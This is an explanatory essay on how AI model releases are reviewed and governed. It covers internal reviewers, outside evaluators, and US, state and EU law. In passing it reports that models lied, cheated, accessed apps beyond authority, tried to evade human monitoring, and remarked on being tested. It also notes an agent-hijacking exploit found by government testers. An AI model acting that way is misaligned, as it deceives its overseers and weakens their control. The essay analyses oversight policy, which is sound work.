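The commercial circumstances suggest that the tests did change the outcome. OpenAI had a launch month in mind, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that observers expected a major improvement over an already impressive model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for software developers, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. A company that had lost interest in a product would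 not usually cancel it at such a time.

On the other hand, an executive who cared only about money might also have cancelled the release. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell. It had also spent the summer explaining why its agents kept breaking into other organisations' systems. Releasing a model that its own tests had found more deceptive and more likely to exceed its authority would have been commercially dangerous, particularly before a stock market listing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was preparing for an expected one.

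The release of GPT-6 Astra also makes it harder to work out what standard OpenAI applied. FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026) reported that the company had launched that model while warning that it sometimes tried to evade human monitoring. Jain's comparison with the predecessor suggests that OpenAI may be unwilling to release a model that behaves worse than the last one. That rule is useful, but it would allow the release of a bad model if the previous one was equally bad.

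OpenAI dropped one release but said it would keep using the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. That is usually what a good reviewer wants. Jackson credits the company for what he calls a "seemingly unilateral" decision, but worries that a private company is making it.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson publicly resigned from OpenAI five days after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. During his three and a half years at the company, he led the safety team's work on transparency and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework.

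In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, releasing products and strengthening the safeguards when something went wrong. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

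His complaint is mostly about the pace of launches and the company's culture, so it is weak evidence that an executive ignored any particular finding. It is fairly strong evidence about working conditions, because he had followed a dozen launches from the inside. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had led the drafting of the company's safety rules, yet he did not think the main problem was a missing rule.

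OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Robinson could accept all of this and still think that the launches came too fast. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a better reply, because it shows that a test result could stop a launch. But it doesn't fully answer him, because a company can stop when a test goes clearly wrong and still leave too little time for problems that take longer to find.

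Some readers online responded that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and have sold. This would be useful to know, because an employee whose shares have made him rich can speak out with little financial risk, while a colleague still waiting for hers may stay silent. That could explain why Robinson spoke when he did, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

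Robinson resigned a day after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they broke its rules on access to sensitive information. In the letter they wrote afterwards, Korbak and colleagues denied being the source of a leak to the press, and said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, argued that the company should explain what kind of information they had mishandled, since that would determine whether dismissal was justified. No link between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation has been reported.

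The letter also contains evidence in OpenAI's favour. The dismissed employees wrote that until that week they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company had encouraged them to consult outside experts. They also mentioned a petition on pacing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees had signed. They had little reason to flatter a company that had just dismissed them, so OpenAI's safety staff probably did feel free to object for much of 2026. The letter doesn't show whether they still do. A fall in the number of objections after October would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the models had improved or that the reviewers were frightened.

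### What an outsider would need to see

Counting blocked releases would not separate a laboratory with strong reviewers from one that ignores them. Take two invented laboratories that each review twenty releases in a year:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases blocked | 0 | 0 |
| Serious objections raised | 30 | 3 |
| Release team changed the model or restricted its use | 24 | 0 |
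| Reviewer withdrew the objection after seeing new evidence | 4 | 0 |
| Executive overrode the reviewer | 2 | 3 |

Laboratories A and B can both truthfully announce that they completed twenty reviews and blocked no releases. Laboratory A made changes after 80 percent of its reviewers' objections, while Laboratory B made none. Anyone who saw only the overrides would think the two laboratories were nearly the same.

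The laboratory would have to record an objection when the reviewer first raises it, in her own words, before anybody edits the report. At Google in 2023, such a record would have preserved the recommendation to block Bard. The laboratory should also record informal remarks, such as the "slightly off" comments about GPT-4o, because otherwise it loses warnings about the problems its tests are worst at catching. An entry should take a reviewer only a minute or two, or she will log only major disputes, and problems that are fixed quietly will still go unrecorded.

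If the release team writes down its plan before the review begins, including the date, the intended users and the safeguards, anyone can see what changed by comparing the plan with what the company released. Without that record, a company could describe a limited launch as a concession to its reviewers when it had intended one all along. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, an outsider would want to know whether OpenAI had already planned to start with a small group of organisations before the tests raised concerns about hacking. The comparison would also be close to the test of influence that US bank regulators proposed in 2011.

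The record should cover cancelled releases as well as overrides, and mention anyone who argued for going ahead with the cancelled ones. It should also show how many days the reviewers had and which tests they left out. Some of this would help attackers or competitors, so a company might publish only the totals and let its directors, or an outside auditor, read the rest.

These figures would all miss objections that reviewers were too afraid to make. The laboratory could look for those with an anonymous survey like the one Boeing gave its delegated safety staff in 2016, asking whether they had felt pressure over a finding and whether they had ever withheld one.

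## Outside reviewers and the law

A laboratory that logs every objection and surveys its reviewers anonymously is still assessing itself, because it employs the reviewers and decides who reads the results. Outside reviewers are supposed to solve this problem. Legislators have begun to include them in laws, but most of the rules so far require a company to describe its risks, and few let anyone stop a model from being deployed.

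### The employer's conflict of interest

The argument for outside review is that a company benefits from a successful release, but much of the harm from a bad one may fall on people with no stake in the company and no say in its decision. The gains in revenue and valuation reach the whole company, including its directors and any reviewer who owns shares. A separate reporting line removes a reviewer from the release manager's control, but every reporting line inside a company ends with people who are responsible for the company's success. An honest reviewer who answers only to the board may therefore still work for an employer that benefits from a risk the public would refuse.

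Companies don't benefit from every risky release. OpenAI probably protected its own business when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. If a defect is likely to embarrass a company within weeks, the company has its own reason to hold the model back, and outside review is much less necessary. The argument for outside review is strongest when the harm would be slow, hard to trace, or too large for the company to pay for.

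An outside reviewer avoids the company's conflict of interest only if the company gives up some control over who the reviewer is, who pays her and what she sees. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were outsiders, but they falsely passed many of the factories that had chosen and paid them.

The usual reply is that outsiders know less, get less time, and need the company's permission to get in at all. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. In the earlier example, an internal reviewer stopped a release over 20 percent of serious defects, and the decision-maker acted on half of what she reported. Suppose an outsider plainly reports 90 percent of what she finds, but finds only 40 percent because she has two weeks and no internal logs:

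0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18

The outside reviewer does slightly worse than the conflicted insider, and making her perfectly frank would raise her chance of stopping the release only to 0.20. Giving her enough access to find 70 percent of defects would raise it to 0.315. If the company used both the insider and an outsider with that access, and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one stopped the release would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.685, or about 0.45. The reply therefore supports giving outsiders more access and keeping the internal reviewers too, rather than doing without outsiders.

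Outside reviewers sometimes find security flaws that developers missed. In September 2025, OpenAI said that US government testers had found two new ones in ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer for its user. The testers could take control about half the time by combining the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

### Access by invitation

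Those testers work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Private evaluators include Apollo Research and METR, which mostly measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own. All four have depended mainly on the developers' consent.

| | Who selects | Who pays | Who controls publication | Power to delay a release |
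|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The company agrees to testing | British taxpayers | Often the company, in its own report; the institute publishes some work itself | None in law |
| CAISI | The company agrees to testing | US taxpayers | Much the same | None in law |
| METR | The company invites it | Mostly donors | Depends on the agreement | None |
| Apollo Research | The company invites it | Terms are rarely public | Depends on the agreement | None |

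A reviewer funded by the government doesn't have to worry about losing a developer's contract, but it still depends on the developer for access to the next model. Google DeepMind confirmed in 2025 that it had given the British institute its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after the public launch, so any defects the institute found would already have reached customers.

METR said in its 2025 reports that it had not taken payment from the companies for its evaluations, although it accepted free use of their models. That is a stricter rule than most auditors follow. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 in August 2025, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for it. METR disclosed this in the report, so readers could take it into account. The same year, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models and published its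 own opinion, but the model in question, Claude Opus 4, had already been on sale for months.

Time can be the tightest limit on an outside review. Apollo first got an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the model's release in February 2026. It saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo decided that a useful answer would need much longer experiments and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this candidly and released the model. Anthropic had published a warning from Apollo about an earlier model, but this time Apollo had none to give, and an evaluator that has not reached a conclusion has no way to delay a release.

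The US government has since asked for more time. An executive order in June 2026 called on developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By December, review seems to have become less voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. An informal approval process may stop a bad model, but developers can't easily contest a refusal, and the public can't check decisions against a published standard.

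### Rules for paid auditors

Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Director of National Intelligence leads the force. If the developers choose the auditors as well as hire them, much of the auditors' independence will depend on the terms under which they are hired.

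The rules for auditing company accounts offer a model. Since 2002, US law has put the audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than its managers, in charge of hiring and paying the auditor. The audit firm may not sell the company many kinds of consulting, and the partner leading the audit must step down after five years. The European Union goes further and normally makes large listed companies change firms after ten years. Changing auditors keeps them from getting too close to a client, but it also loses their knowledge of that client. In Gujarat, a three-year limit did not keep auditors honest while the factories they audited still chose them. Because so few auditors are qualified to review AI laboratories, taking the choice of auditor away from management would probably achieve more there than a short limit on how long each auditor can serve.

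The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, would create two separate roles for outside reviewers. Each large developer would hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

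Several of the rules for verifiers would fix problems that internal reviewers have faced. The verifier would send her report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so nobody at the company could remove a recommendation before the regulator saw it, as reportedly happened with Google's Bard. She could see unredacted records and question staff, and her report would have to describe any material limit on her access. The regulator could also order an extra assessment to reproduce her findings, which would serve as a back-check.

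The verifier would also have a reason to be right, because the regulator would have to revoke her licence if models she had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The exception would be if she had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored an adequate remedy. This might lead her to list every weakness she could imagine, much as reviewers do when their employer counts findings. And if three verifiers served five laboratories, the regulator would hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence.

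The developer would still choose its verifier. The bill's rules for auditors and verifiers don't limit how long one may serve the same client, though the regulator could add a limit. The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proved wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, endorsed the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases and called for verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Because of the immunity, the regulator would have to provide nearly all of that accountability.

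Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the bill's test for adequate safeguards. An expert in cyberattacks has no special skill in estimating benefits, and her client can always predict larger ones. Assessments would take place at least every six months rather than before each release, so customers could be using a model before the verifier had examined it.

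### California and New York

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, among US states and abroad, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that covers how it assesses catastrophic risk, how it uses the results in release decisions, and how it uses third parties to check those results. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though it could apparently comply by saying that they were not involved at all.

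The act gives nobody the power to block a release, but it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. This gives an internal reviewer some indirect help. If a laboratory wrote into its framework that only the board could overrule her, an executive who overruled her would put the company in breach of state law. The company could amend the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Perhaps for that reason, companies have been careful about what they promise.

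In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger rule, a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, the governor obtained amendments that replaced this ban with disclosure and reporting duties much like California's. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

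### The European rules

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the people doing the review in much more detail. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the code must allocate responsibility for overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the whole process works. These four responsibilities are close to the three lines with a board above them. The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for the activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. An executive who runs both research and safety, as one at OpenAI was reportedly about to do in July 2026, could not properly fill that role. The code also asks for incentives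 and enough independence to encourage unbiased assessments. This is closer to the 2011 bank guidance than to anything in the American state laws.

Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they looked early for suitable evaluators, for instance through a public call, and found none. The second exception is realistic in a field with few evaluators. It also gives developers a reason not to look very hard, although they have to explain themselves to the EU's AI Office.

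Under the code, a company should not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the company itself decides whether they are. The power to block a model comes from the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to show only that the measure is necessary and appropriate, not that a disaster is imminent. But the developer doesn't have to hand over its report on a model until the model goes on sale, so the Commission will usually be able to act only after release.

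### Protection for staff who speak up

An outside reviewer often depends on an employee to tell her where to look. California's act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which covers most internal reviewers. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter.

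These protections have wide gaps, though. California's act does not cover contractors or a product engineer who stumbles on a buried test result, and it would not clearly protect someone who took a concern to an outside safety organisation, however good the reason. New York's act leaves staff to the state's general labour law, which covers more kinds of workers but was not written with AI in mind. Staff may also disagree with their employer about why it punished them. Hashim and Irwin report that one of the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed believed they had been "fired for prioritizing safety", while the company cited a breach of its rules.

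EU law protects people, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act. Signatories to the code also promise not to retaliate against a worker who gives the authorities information about serious risks. The code treats anonymous surveys of whether staff feel able to raise concerns as one sign of a healthy company.

Draft federal legislation in the United States has not consistently protected whistleblowers. A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, included protection, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, but ARI objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July version gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. That version would let any member of the public confidentially report a safety incident, but a reviewer worried about an upcoming launch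 would not yet have an incident to report.

### Three federal bills

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would go beyond disclosure. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who could block a model and what that person would have to find first.

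| | Who could stop a model | On what finding | Who examines the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The model presents a present or impending catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | The government, by withholding approval | None; the developer needs approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
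| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce Secretary | The model appears unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the company |

The FRONTIER Act's order would be the narrowest of these powers, though the definition of "imminent" makes it broader than it sounds. The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in one incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve a weapon, a model escaping control, or certain crimes by a model that nobody is supervising. An "imminent" catastrophic risk is one that is present or impending. On a literal reading, the Secretary could act when the risk exists now, even if nobody is yet planning an attack, but a judge might well read "imminent" more strictly. A verifier who concluded that such a risk existed would have 72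 hours to tell the Secretary but would have no power to stop anything herself.

The order could block all of a model's uses or only some, and could apply to training and internal use as well as sales. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and say what would end the order, which is more than most laboratories require of an executive who overrides a reviewer. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

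Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would keep a model off the market until the government approves it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow its sale unless the Secretary finds a danger. The difference would matter most in cases like Claude Opus 4.6, where the evaluator couldn't reach a conclusion. The FRONTIER Act would allow the release of such a model, while the MONITOR Act would presumably block it.

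The SAFE AI Act would put reviewers closest to the work, with government evaluators testing models inside the companies before internal and external use, against standards set by the government. Most of the draft would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power would start almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes that power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Like any embedded reviewers, evaluators who spend years inside one company may grow fond of it, but the company would not set their pay.

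Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk, above similar thresholds, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That could be right if courts treated the listed grounds as the only legal grounds for blocking a model.

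### The case against a power to block

A government with the power to block a model could use it for bad reasons. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary would have to consult the new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the text creates this post in a single line and that the Secretary appoints the under secretary. OpenAI's leadership has similar control over its Safety Advisory Group. The Commerce Department also exists partly to promote American business, and an administration might be lenient with a favoured company or harsh with one it was in dispute with. In early 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Written findings and quick access to a court would reduce the risk of abuse but not eliminate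 it.

Regulators may also be too cautious. An official who approves a disastrous model will face a public inquiry, but nobody will question her about a useful medical tool that arrived a year late. A laboratory has the opposite problem, because it bears most of the losses from delay and little of the harm from a bad release. Competition makes excessive caution more damaging, since an order against an American company does not restrict a comparable model whose weights a foreign company has already published. These objections weigh more against requiring approval for every release than against an emergency power, which an official would use rarely and have to justify each time.

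The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a requirement for assessment before release would constrain laboratories only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch. If five laboratories each released six models a year and each review took a team six weeks, the work would take 180 team-weeks, or about four teams working 45 weeks a year, which looks feasible. If the law also covered every internal version, and that meant ten times as many reviews, it would take forty teams of people whom the laboratories also want to hire. An understaffed regulator with a fixed deadline would then have to choose, as the drug reviewers did, between approving in a hurry and missing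 the date.

The alternative is to leave review voluntary. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The record of outside testing supports this. Evaluators have found defects and some companies have published unflattering results, but every evaluator had access because a company agreed to it. The companies most likely to agree are probably not the ones that most need outside review.
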